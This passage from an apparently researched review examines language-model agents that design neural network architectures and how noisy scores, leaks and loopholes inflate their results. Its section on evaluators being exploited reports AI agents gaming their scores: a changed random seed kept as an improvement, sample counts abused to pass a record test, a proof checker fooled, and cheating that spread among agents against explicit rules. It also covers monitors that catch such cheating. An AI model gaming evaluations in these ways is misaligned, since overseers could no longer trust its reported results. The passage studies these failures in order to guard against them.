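Here $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the query, key and value at position $t$, and $o_t$ is the output. Each step adds one key-value pair to the matrix, and multiplying the matrix by a query returns the values whose keys resemble it. The computation per position stays the same however long the text is, but the stored pairs interfere with one another as they accumulate.

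DeltaNet, the design from which ASI-Arch started, reduces this problem by checking what the memory already returns for a key and storing only the correction:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how much of the correction to apply. Suppose the memory returns 5 for a key of length 1, and the text now pairs that key with 3. Plain linear attention adds the two and returns 8 from then on. DeltaNet with $\beta_t=1$ finds an error of -2, stores it, and returns 3.

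People have since improved on this rule. Gated DeltaNet also lets old contents fade, and Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2) uses separate gates for erasing and writing. Mamba2 and GLA let the memory fade at a rate that depends on the text, but they don't use the correction.

### ASI-Arch: 1,773 experiments on one layer

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) introduced ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose, program, train and analyse new versions of DeltaNet. They compared its designs with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo and called the system a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. In October 2026 they released a version with more experiments and a plainer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

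ASI-Arch repeats the following cycle:

1. The program draws a parent at random from the ten best designs so far, plus four examples from ranks 11 to 50. A language model reads summaries of these designs and related entries from a library of published research, then writes a short motivation and the code for a modified layer.
2. Another model compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects repeats. A code check looks for excessive cost and for mistakes that would let the network see later words.
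3. The program trains the network. If the code crashes, the language model receives the error log and repairs it. Runs that take far too long, or whose loss is suspiciously low, stop early.
4. A further model analyses the results, and the program stores the analysis for later rounds.

The model could write any code that stayed within the limits people had set in its instructions. The code had to keep the layer's inputs and outputs, its width and its number of heads (the parallel copies of the mechanism), and its computation had to grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. The search space was therefore every program that could replace one DeltaNet layer within these limits. This space is far larger than a list of cells, but it doesn't include changes to the rest of the network.

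The score that decides which designs become parents is

$$F=\frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\right]$$

The first two terms measure improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and test accuracy. The sigmoid $\sigma$ stretches small differences and flattens large ones. $J$ is based on a language model's score for the design's originality, complexity, correctness and training behaviour. The score $s$ runs from 1 to 10, and the program converts it to $J=(s-1)/9$. Yixiu Liu and colleagues fixed the scale by setting DeltaNet at 5 points and Gated DeltaNet at 10, which gives $J$ values of 0.44 and 1.

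The search tested designs at three sizes. The first stage used networks with 20 million weights, trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested on 500 questions per benchmark. Promising designs were then trained at 340 million weights, again on a billion tokens, and five finalists at 1.3 billion. The whole search took 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), less than half of what the NASNet search used in 2017.

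Yixiu Liu and colleagues call 105 designs from their 1,773 experiments state of the art (106 in the first version of the paper). The label means only that the designs beat DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters after a short training run. Their margins over Gated DeltaNet range from 0.27 to 2.48 percentage points on the average of seven tests. Comparing the finalists at full size is a stricter test.

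### How much the five finalists gained

All five finalists add gates that divide the work between several paths, such as a short convolution, a longer one and the delta memory. In FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, each path has its own sigmoid gate, so the network can use local and distant information at the same time. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, reprint the main results, with average accuracies in percent:

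| Model | Designer | Eight tests used in the search | Six other tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
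| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

Weixian Xu and colleagues point out that the best finalist's gain over DeltaNet, 0.97 points, is nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. But this compares the best of five machine designs with a single human design. The five gain 0.56 points on average, and the weakest scores below Mamba2.

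The gains are also smaller on tests that did not guide the search. On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the eight tests used in the search and by 0.29 on the other six. Four of the five finalists still beat DeltaNet on those six, while Mamba2 scores slightly below it.

Differences of this size can come from one test. Gated DeltaNet had beaten DeltaNet at 340 million weights but finishes last here, mainly because it scored 54% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where DeltaNet scored 61%. That gap lowers its average over 14 tests by almost half a point, nearly as much as the typical finalist gained. Almost a third of FusionGatedFIRNet's total gain also comes from one test, WinoGrande.

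The advantage seems to shrink with scale, too. At 340 million weights, FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 2.86 points on the average of seven tests. At 1.3 billion weights and with more training, its lead on the same tests was 1.44 points.

It's unclear how many tokens the large models were trained on. Yixiu Liu and colleagues give 15 billion and Weixian Xu and colleagues give 100 billion for what appear to be the same results. The number of training steps in the first paper fits the smaller figure, but the scores fit the larger one. For example, Gated DeltaNet scores 57.55% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation. In a later study, a Gated DeltaNet of about the same size scored 57.47% after 100 billion tokens.

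Models trained on the same number of tokens can use different amounts of computation. The finalists process 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training, so DeltaNet could train on 21 to 48% more text in the same time. The finalists also need 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 for DeltaNet, and train 7 to 23% more slowly than Mamba2. Specially written GPU code might narrow these gaps, but ASI-Arch doesn't produce such code. The table therefore shows that the finalists learn somewhat more from each token, but not whether they would do better with the same amount of computation.

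### The grade, the scaling law and the later experiments

The language model's grade makes up a third of the score, so ASI-Arch partly selects designs that another language model rates highly. Raising a grade from 5 to 8 adds 0.11 to a score that runs from 0 to 1, even if the network works no better. Yixiu Liu and colleagues included the grade because they feared that a purely numerical score would reward designs that exploit the tests. That worry is reasonable, but the grade can also be wrong, and its influence grows during the run. Once most of the leading designs have similar numerical scores, the sigmoid flattens the remaining differences and the grade determines more of the ranking. Comparisons at larger sizes measure actual performance, so a high grade can't make a bad network do well in them, but the grades do influence which ideas the system develops.

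The original paper also claimed the first scaling law for scientific discovery. The evidence was one graph from one search, in which the number of state-of-the-art designs rose in a straight line with computing time. A straight line only means that the success rate stayed constant, at about one design in 17. A program that wrote each design independently, with a 6% chance of beating the baseline, would produce the same graph. The graph also counts designs above a fixed threshold, so the line can keep rising even if the best design never improves. In the revised conclusion, the researchers write more cautiously that they saw no sign of saturation.

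They also ran the search twice more with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 120 results each. The best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3 (the sum of the score's three parts), and the two runs developed similarly. This makes it less likely that the original search was a fluke, but the reruns were only 7% as long, and the score includes the judge's grade. In one rerun, the best score did not change between the 20th and the 100th result.

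Another run replaced the library that people had compiled with one that GPT-5.5 assembled. The run reached 2.55 points, so the system apparently does not need people to choose its reading material.

ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, each made 120 attempts using the same language model. ASI-Arch reduced the training loss by 6.4% from DeltaNet's level, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve. Part of the difference arose because about 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a usable network, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, which gave ASI-Arch more than four times as many results to choose from.

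The most informative addition tests whether the ideas work outside DeltaNet. The system summarized its 105 best designs as general rules and applied them to three other families at 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose from 45.55% to 47.60% for GLA, from 47.84% to 48.19% for Mamba2, and from 47.67% to 47.81% for HGRN2, another recurrent design. The gain for GLA is large, but GLA is closely related to DeltaNet and was the weakest of the three. Its improved version still scores slightly below the unmodified versions of the other two. The gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 are small enough to be chance, especially because the researchers report a selected variant for each family.

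ASI-Evolve extends the same loop to other parts of AI development. Weixian Xu and colleagues used it to write rules for cleaning training text, which raised a 3-billion-weight model's average on 18 tests from 40.17% to 44.13%. They also used it to design reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models, and the best of these raised accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems from 67.5% to 80%. The new architecture result is a network that predicts which drugs bind to which proteins. It improved on its starting point by 6.94 points in the hardest setting, where the drugs or proteins are new to the network. The researchers compared search frameworks on a problem that needs less compute, packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ASI-Evolve matched the best known results in as few as 17 rounds, and did so more reliably than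 OpenEvolve. This is evidence that the loop can improve programs, but circle packing differs from network design because each attempt takes seconds and has an exact score.

### A team of agents with a fixed training budget

Many of these uncertainties come from comparisons that are not compute-matched. In October 2026, a different group, Yujian Liu and colleagues, reported a search in which 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, tried to improve GDN2. Every candidate received the same total training computation, fixed in advance, so a network that needed more operations per token was trained on fewer tokens. A candidate also failed if a training step took more than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

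They were more interested in how to organize the agents than in the number of designs. Each of their agents worked as a researcher with its own speciality, described in about 2,000 words. One specialized in filtering noisy signals, another in computer caches, and another in data structures for endless streams. Each kept private notes, and all could read a shared record of proposals and results. By contrast, earlier systems such as ASI-Arch give agents fixed roles, while AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, by Pepe and colleagues (2026), pool designs from agents that search independently.

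Only one researcher proposes at a time, and the program chooses which by computing a score for each:

$$A_i=\bar r_i+0.25\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\sum_k N_k\right)}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is researcher $i$'s average reward and $N_i$ is its number of turns, with older turns counting less in both. A researcher earns a reward only if its design beats the best one known when it began. The second term favors researchers that have had few turns. If the total is 40, a researcher with one turn gets a bonus of 0.48 and one with four turns gets 0.24. The first therefore gets the next turn unless the second's average reward is at least 0.24 higher.

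Two reviewers then examine the proposal without knowing who wrote it. One checks the mathematics and how much computation the design needs, and the other checks whether the idea is new and worth testing. If the proposal passes, the researcher revises it, a separate agent programs it, and the computer trains and tests it. Finally, the researcher records what the result implies for its hypothesis.

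The team had 80 turns and completed 63 evaluations. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), appeared on turn 68.

### Two memories that share an error

CFDN keeps GDN2's matrix $S$ and adds a second memory, a single vector $m$. The matrix's contribution to the output depends on the query $q$, while the vector adds the same amount for every query. If we leave out the gates, the fading and some scaling, the output is $S^\top q+cm$, where $c$ is a learned number that controls the vector's influence.

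When a new key and value arrive, the two memories first make a joint prediction, and the layer computes the error:

$$\delta=v-\left(S^\top k+cm\right)$$

It then corrects the vector, computes what error is left, and corrects the matrix:

$$m'=m+c\,\delta,\qquad S'=S+k\left(v-S^\top k-cm'\right)^\top$$

The vector corrects a share $c^2$ of the error, and the matrix corrects the remaining $1-c^2$. Suppose the correct value is 10, the joint prediction is 6, and $c^2$ is 0.1. The error is 4, so the vector corrects 0.4 and the matrix corrects 3.6. The vector's correction raises the answer to every future query by 0.4, while the matrix's correction affects only queries that resemble this key. Information that many positions share can therefore collect in the vector, leaving more room in the matrix for specific key-value pairs.

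In the actual network, the vector's share of each error starts below 1%, and the limits on the learned numbers keep it below about 16%. But unlike the matrix, the vector does not fade by itself, so small corrections can add up over a long text.

The specialist in linear attention proposed adding the vector, drawing on earlier published work. Another researcher let the network learn a reference point from which the matrix measures its keys, and the specialist in adaptive filtering adjusted the size of the corrections to match. The next version updated the matrix first. It predicted text better but did worse on common-sense questions and retrieval, so a fourth researcher reversed the order, which produced CFDN.

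### How the gains changed on fuller tests

During the search, the team saw how well each network predicted text, answered common-sense questions, and retrieved a piece of information hidden in a long text. The combined score, called utility, averages the improvements over GDN2 on these three measures, each divided by its typical variation. CFDN scored 1.04. The table compares CFDN with GDN2 during the search, on the full tests at the same size, and on the full tests at 1.3 billion weights. Each cell gives GDN2's result first and CFDN's second.

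| Measure | Search tests, 150 million weights | Full tests, 150 million weights | Full tests, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 28.91% → 50.00% | 25.79% → 29.76% | 66.86% → 67.29% |
| Common-sense accuracy | 44.48% → 44.63% | 43.60% → 43.29% | 52.65% → 54.53% |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 14.32 → 13.99 | 34.93 → 33.84 | 16.05 → 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 10.40 → 10.13 | 54.74 → 52.33 | 11.22 → 11.04 |

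(The perplexities in the first column use a different way of counting and are not comparable with the others.)

CFDN's lead in retrieval fell from 21 points on the search test to 4 on the full test, then to 0.4 at the larger size. The first drop happened without any change to the network. To save time, the search test supplied the first token of the answer, then checked whether the network ranked each later token first, given the correct tokens before it. In the full test, the network had to write the whole answer itself. On one task with texts of 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98% on the search test and 1% on the full test, while GDN2 went from 25% to 19%. Evidently CFDN could continue an answer once given the first token, but rarely produced that token itself. Its advantage on the full test came mostly from other tasks. On a second retrieval task with texts of 2,000 tokens, for example, it scored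 81% compared with GDN2's 46%.

The other gains held up better. CFDN predicted both collections of text better than GDN2 at both sizes, with perplexity 3 to 4% lower at 150 million weights and about 2% lower at 1.3 billion. Its common-sense accuracy was slightly lower than GDN2's at the small size and 1.9 points higher at the large one. Over two-fifths of that gain again comes from BoolQ, where GDN2 did unusually badly.

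Yujian Liu and colleagues also tested the large models on six tasks that the search had not used, all of which involved finding facts in real documents. CFDN averaged 33.41% and GDN2 averaged 32.52%. Almost all of the difference comes from one task, because CFDN's gains and losses on the other five nearly cancel out.

Each large model was trained only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Still, CFDN had the best average in every category among the four models the researchers trained, even though one of the others, Gated DeltaNet, learned from 15% more text. The improvement in text prediction looks real. Calling CFDN a breakthrough in retrieval would be a poor summary of the results, though a reader who saw only the search score might have thought it was one.

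### What the team's organization and its goal contributed

To find out which parts of the organization mattered, Yujian Liu and colleagues repeated the search without each of them.

| Version of the team | Completed evaluations | Best utility | Designs better than the one they modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 63 | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No specialities | 67 | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 65 | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
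| Researchers take turns in a fixed order | 68 | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The full team found the best design by a clear margin. The team without specialities reached its best result on turn 22 and never improved on it, which is consistent with the view that similar researchers soon run out of ideas.

But each version ran only once, and the best of 60 or 70 designs depends heavily on luck. The last column shows that a third of the designs improved on their predecessor when the researchers simply took turns, compared with only 22% in the full team. The team without specialities also did better than the full team on this measure. Improving on a weak predecessor is easier, so this measure is no better a guide to quality than the maximum. But because the two measures rank the teams differently, the case for specialities and adaptive turns rests largely on one design, CFDN. Private memory has somewhat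 stronger support, because the team without it did worse on both measures.

The results also depended on the goal. In another run, the team aimed only to improve text prediction. The best design from that run had a lower perplexity than CFDN on LAMBADA (46.40 compared with 52.33) but a higher one on WikiText (34.59 compared with 33.84), and it did worse than CFDN on common sense and retrieval. Its common-sense accuracy was 42.25%, below even GDN2's 43.60%. Perplexity averages over many words, so a network can improve on it without getting better at the few words that decide whether an answer is right. Many automated research systems optimize only such an average.

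### Letting an ordinary search take over

Unlike these experiments, AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, separates the contribution of the language model's knowledge from that of the search. It does this by using a different program for each.

First, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) proposes complete networks with their training recipes and uses the results to propose new ones, for at most 160 evaluations. It then keeps the layout of its best network, marks up to 20 places in it as slots, and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each slot. This gives at most about $10^{18}$ combinations, as many as in the DARTS space, but the language model has designed them for one particular task. Finally, the regularized evolution of Real and colleagues searches the combinations, again for at most 160 evaluations.

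AgentNAS achieved the best result on 11 of 17 tasks when compared with published results, including those from networks that experts designed for the task. The network that the language model wrote in the first phase already beat all of those published results on ten tasks, so most of the success came from that phase.

The training recipe explains only part of this. Jeong and colleagues took the first network the model proposed and let the model tune only the recipe. On CIFARTile, the task with four pictures in a grid, this lowered the error from 70% to 57%. Letting the model change the architecture as well lowered it to 11%. Architecture changes helped more than recipe changes on five of six tasks. The exception was identifying the language of a few words, where the first network already had the lowest test error.

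The language model improves its networks quickly and then levels off. In experiments with three models, Jeong and colleagues tested whether, at that point, it was better to use the remaining budget for more proposals or to switch to evolution. Switching produced better final networks for several combinations of task and model, but not all. They suggest that the model makes each proposal as a fresh attempt, whereas evolution systematically tries combinations of parts.

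The benefit looks smaller in repeated runs than in the main results. On images projected onto a sphere, error fell from 45.1% to 38.7% during the last phase of the single run in the main results, but only from 47.4% to 45.2% on average over ten seeds. Jeong and colleagues found significant gains on three of the six tasks they repeated, and on the other three the average got slightly worse. Testing six tasks makes it more likely that some gains will appear significant by chance. With the usual correction for this, only the gain on predicting chess results would remain significant.

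The kind of search made little difference. Evolution and random search each won on three of six tasks, as one might expect from older comparisons in spaces full of good networks. The language model seems to have produced a good search space, which people used to design by hand. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.3% with 160 evaluations among the language model's modules, compared with 69.1% with 1,000 evaluations in einspace.

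The language model doesn't always do this job well. For Darcy Flow, the fluid problem, all three models proposed a suitable type of network. But Sonnet's slots offered no real alternatives for the network's most important layers, so the evolutionary search had nothing useful to change. Claude Haiku 4.5's slots for the same task repeatedly failed the validity check. With the open model Qwen3.6, the last phase helped on one of six tasks and hurt on the other five, partly because some of the modules were defective.

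### Choosing which design to develop further

EvoTreeNAD has language models design and program the networks, and focuses on choosing which earlier design they should modify. It stores every network in a family tree that begins with an empty root, so people don't supply a search space or a starting architecture. At each step, the program follows the most promising branch down the tree and stops at the first network with room for another child. One language model reads the history of that branch and suggests a change, and another writes the code for it.

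A branch includes all descendants, and its value is the average score of its best networks. For example, if the top half counts, a branch whose networks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 has a value of 0.85, whereas the plain average would be 0.55. Failed experiments therefore don't count against a branch that also produces very good networks. But a branch with one early success followed by many failures loses value, because the number of networks included in the average grows with the branch.

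Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives on CIFAR-10, using the same language model and three runs of 100 steps for each:

| How the program chooses what to modify | Average accuracy | Range of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every network written independently | 96.71% | 96.59–96.94% |
| Always continue from the best new child | 96.77% | 96.34–97.06% |
| Branch value from all members | 96.32% | 95.66–96.81% |
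| Branch value from the best members (EvoTreeNAD) | 97.25% | 97.11–97.39% |

The first row is the language-model version of random search. The same comparison would also have helped in interpreting ASI-Arch's straight line. EvoTreeNAD beats this baseline by about half a point, and its worst run is better than the best run of any alternative. With only three runs each, this is good evidence, but not proof, that the choice of parent matters. A bad rule for choosing the parent can also be worse than no rule, since averaging over all members did worse than writing every network independently.

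In longer runs, EvoTreeNAD found a network with a CIFAR-10 error of 2.05% after 0.63 GPU-days of search. Yu and colleagues list it ahead of all the earlier methods in their comparison, including DARTS at 2.76%. But they took the other results from publications that used different training recipes. Yang and colleagues had already reached 1.85% in 2019 by training a random DARTS architecture with an elaborate recipe.

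The method did better on medical images, where people have spent less effort on tuning. Its network correctly classified 92.6% of eye scans from the OCTMNIST collection, while the best earlier result in the comparison was 80.0%. It also led by 4.2 percentage points on a collection of tissue images and by 0.9 points on one of kidney cells.

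## How noise and loopholes in the score mislead a search

A network can come first in a search because it is better than the others, because its training run was lucky, or because its code exploits a fault in the scoring. The score alone doesn't show which. Language-model agents make this problem worse because they can try many candidates and write almost any code.

### Why the best score is usually too high

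Suppose a search tests $n$ equally good networks, and chance adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$ to each score. On average, the best score will exceed the networks' true score by about $1.5s$ if $n$ is 10, $2.5s$ if it is 100 and $3.2s$ if it is 1,000. The best score therefore tends to rise as the search continues, even though no network is better than the others.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the figures needed to estimate a realistic noise level. The company let agents using 18 language models look for ways to train a network with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times and reach an average loss below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target. A version whose true loss is 3.28 would pass this test by luck about once in a thousand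 attempts, so the gap of 0.00141 equals 3.09 standard deviations of the average. The average of eight runs therefore has a standard deviation of $0.00141/3.09$, or 0.00046, and a single run has one $\sqrt{8}$ times as large, or about 0.0013.

If 100 versions all had a true loss of 3.28 and each ran once, the best would score about 3.2767. That looks like a gain of 0.0033, more than twice the margin required for a record, although no version is better than any other. Training each version eight times would reduce the expected false gain to 0.0011, slightly too little for a record. But with 1,000 versions it would be 0.0015, so even this stricter test lets false records through if agents try enough versions.

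In most searches some networks really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model in which true quality also follows a normal distribution, here with standard deviation $d$. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+s^2}$$

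If the true differences between architectures are as large as the noise, half of the top-scoring architecture's lead over the average disappears on a retest. In the DARTS space, where random seeds account for about a quarter of the variance, about a quarter of the lead should disappear.

Comparing candidates with a baseline adds another error. If the baseline had an unlucky run, every candidate looks too good by comparison, and testing more candidates doesn't correct this. Researchers therefore need to retrain the winner and the baseline with new random seeds and leave the original runs out of the average. In the example, eight new runs of the winner would average about 3.28, give or take 0.0005. If researchers retrain ten finalists and report only the best average, that result will again look better than it should because of luck, though by a smaller amount.

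Yujian Liu and colleagues trained all their networks with the same seed, 3407. This makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't remove the noise from comparisons between networks, because the same seed can be lucky for one architecture and unlucky for another.

New seeds also don't remove luck in the choice of test questions, because an architecture that happens to suit those questions may do well on them again. Only a test set that played no part in the search can reveal this kind of luck. The search that produced CFDN used eight common-sense tests of 256 questions each, and CFDN led GDN2 on them by 0.15 percentage points, or three questions out of 2,048.

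### Loops that keep every apparent improvement

Many agents repeatedly change a program, score it, and keep the change if the score improves. Hu and Tang studied this rule in runs where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang measured the true effect on 600 other questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. In later runs, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

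In *PACE* (2026), agents under the same rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and an audit judged 72 to 100% of these to be false improvements. When a change first had to pass a statistical test, the agents made fewer than one change per run.

Stricter rules also reject good changes. *ScienceClaw* (2026) gives an example with two test episodes, where a change has a 50% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of making it worse. If the rule only requires that more episodes improve than get worse, the change passes 65% of the time. If both episodes have to improve, it passes 25% of the time. For a useless change with a 10% chance of either effect, the stricter rule lowers the pass rate from 17% to 1%.

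As a compromise, *AutoScientists* (2026) proposes accepting gains larger than two standard deviations of seed noise immediately and retesting smaller gains with a second seed. The two-deviation threshold is more lenient than it looks because both the old and new scores contain noise. If each program has run once, a new program that is no better than the old one will exceed the threshold about 8% of the time.

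None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested beat the simple one over whole runs, possibly because a lucky score is hard to beat, so the current version already blocks many later changes. A noisy score may therefore be good enough to guide a search, as long as nobody reports it as the result. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

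### When a layer has access to the next word

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. To save time, the computer processes a whole training text at once, so the correct next token is already among the inputs, and the code has to stop each position from using it. If a new layer fails to do this, information leaks from later tokens to earlier positions.

Suppose the text is a series of coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. A correct model can't do better than give each flip a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Now add a layer that passes token $t+1$ to position $t$. The model only has to copy this token, so it can give the right answer a probability of 0.99, for a perplexity of about 1.01. When the model generates text, however, the next token doesn't exist yet. If the code puts a 0 in its place, the model predicts 0 with 99% confidence every time. On real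 coin flips, it would be wrong half the time, and its perplexity would be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}}\approx10$$

which is much worse than guessing.

Other leaks are harder to notice. For example, a layer might subtract the average of the whole text from every position. If the text is four flips that average 0.75 and the first three are 1, 1 and 0, the last must be 1.

A causality test detects both kinds of leak. The tester runs the network on a text, changes only the tokens after position $t$, and runs it again. The network's internal values, or hidden states, up to position $t$ must stay the same, apart from rounding errors. The texts "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off", for instance, must produce the same hidden states for "the cat". In mathematical terms, the hidden state $h_t$ must not depend on any later input $x_j$:

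$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_j}=0\quad\text{for all } j>t$$

The tester should try several positions and text lengths, because a layer that processes text in blocks may leak only within a block. Testing the network after training also helps, since a gate that starts almost closed can hide a leak at first.

Xu and colleagues explain that ASI-Arch applied such a test to models with 340 million weights. The earlier stage's code check and loss monitor should catch direct copying, but they could miss the averaging layer because it gives only a small advantage on long texts. A design with a small leak could therefore have influenced later proposals before the stricter test removed it.

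### Searches that exploit their evaluators

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a setup in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. Each version trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps changes that lower the validation score in bits per byte. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which describes a related system, defines this score as

$$\text{bpb}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\log_2 p_i$$

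where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

The agent had instructions to leave the evaluation code alone, but it could edit the code that set the random seed. One of the improvements it kept was a change of seed from 42 to 137, but seed 137 did not help in a later session. *vibe research* (jeffhernandez1995, 2026) gives the seed change as a reason to doubt that such systems do autonomous science. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that Karpathy called these gains "fragile" and acknowledged that hundreds of experiments on one validation set could lead to overfitting. The seed change is a counterexample to the claim in *AutoResearch-RL* that, with a fixed training time, a better score reflects a genuine difference in capability.

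The results of whole searches also vary. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy considered neural architecture search much less powerful than autoresearch. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared autoresearch with older tuning methods, which could adjust 14 settings, including the network's depth and width. They ran each method three times for 24 hours. The tuning method TPE averaged 0.9768 bits per byte, and an agent that edited the code with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9770. The standard deviations between searches were 0.0019 and 0.0027, so the two are effectively tied, although the paper concludes that the agent falls short of TPE. The tuning method CMA-ES averaged 0.9785, but its best search reached 0.9741. Someone who saw only each method's best search could easily have ranked CMA-ES above TPE.

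*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation data as known ways these loops raise a score without improving the model. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users who scaled up autoresearch said its main weakness was overfitting to the validation score.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) checks how much of each gain remains on a separate test. For 12 changes already known to be good, including better position encodings, 93% of the gain remained on average. For eight changes designed to raise only the score, such as an order of examples that suits the validation data, 11% remained. In real searches, the gap between scores on the two tests widened over time, which a constant difference in difficulty between the tests wouldn't explain.

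Prime Intellect also found that some agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass its statistical test for records. An agent that can choose how many runs to count can keep adding them until the average happens to pass. The company therefore fixed the eight seeds and put the check in a program the agents couldn't change. A language model that monitored the new runs found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

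*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar monitor into the search itself. One of its eight agents blocks gains that come from leaked test data or changes to the evaluation. The system produced 105 models that scored better than the published originals, and the value of these results depends partly on how reliably this agent blocked such gains.

When agents share their results, an exploit can spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test, and only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

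Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30% to 12%. The model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

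Systems such as ASI-Arch also give their agents earlier designs as examples, so a design that exploits the score could become a model for later ones. No one has shown this kind of spread in architecture search. Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit did not always carry over to new tasks. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Still, it seems safer to delete exploits from a shared record than to keep them with a label.

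Other agents can also help expose an exploit. *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, in The Indian Express, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some of them found a way to fool the automated checker and shared it. Others audited the false proofs and warned their peers.

### Whether a ranking holds at larger sizes

Even an accurate ranking of small networks may be wrong for large ones, because some designs benefit more from size than others. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is $(N/20)^{-0.10}$ for design P and $1.03\,(N/20)^{-0.12}$ for design Q, where $N$ is the number of weights in millions. At 20 million weights, Q's avoidable loss is 3% higher than P's. The two are equal at about 88 million weights, and at 1.3 billion Q's is 5% lower. A search that compared the designs at 20 million weights would therefore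 reject Q, even though Q is better at 1.3 billion.

The training recipe can also change how designs rank. ASI-Arch used one billion training tokens at both model sizes. That was 50 tokens per weight for models with 20 million weights, but only about 3 for the 340-million-weight models in its second stage, so that stage favoured designs that learn quickly at the start. Yujian Liu and colleagues used the same peak learning rate at 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, which may have suited some of their designs better at one size than at the other.

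Their four architectures are a small test of whether rankings transfer between sizes. The order was the same at both sizes for perplexity on LAMBADA and for average accuracy on the artificial retrieval tasks, so Kendall's tau was 1 for each. For common-sense accuracy, tau was -0.33, and GDN2 fell from first to last. This change in order may be due to chance, because the common-sense averages differed by less than 2 points at either size and each network had only one training run.

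Averages can also hide large changes on individual tasks. On one retrieval task with texts of 4,000 tokens, CFDN beat GDN2 by 34% to 9% at the small size but lost by 74% to 89% at 1.3 billion weights.

Some improvements carry over to larger networks. Karpathy applied changes that autoresearch had found on a 12-layer network to a 24-layer one, and adlrocha reports that they cut the cost of the full training run by 11%. But many of autoresearch's changes adjusted training settings rather than the architecture.

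CFDN and ASI-Arch's best finalist both had smaller leads at 1.3 billion weights, but this doesn't prove that either design scales badly. A winner's score is usually too high, so its lead would probably shrink even if it were retested at the original size. Retraining the small networks with new seeds would show how much of the drop was due to selection.

### A reporting protocol and its cost

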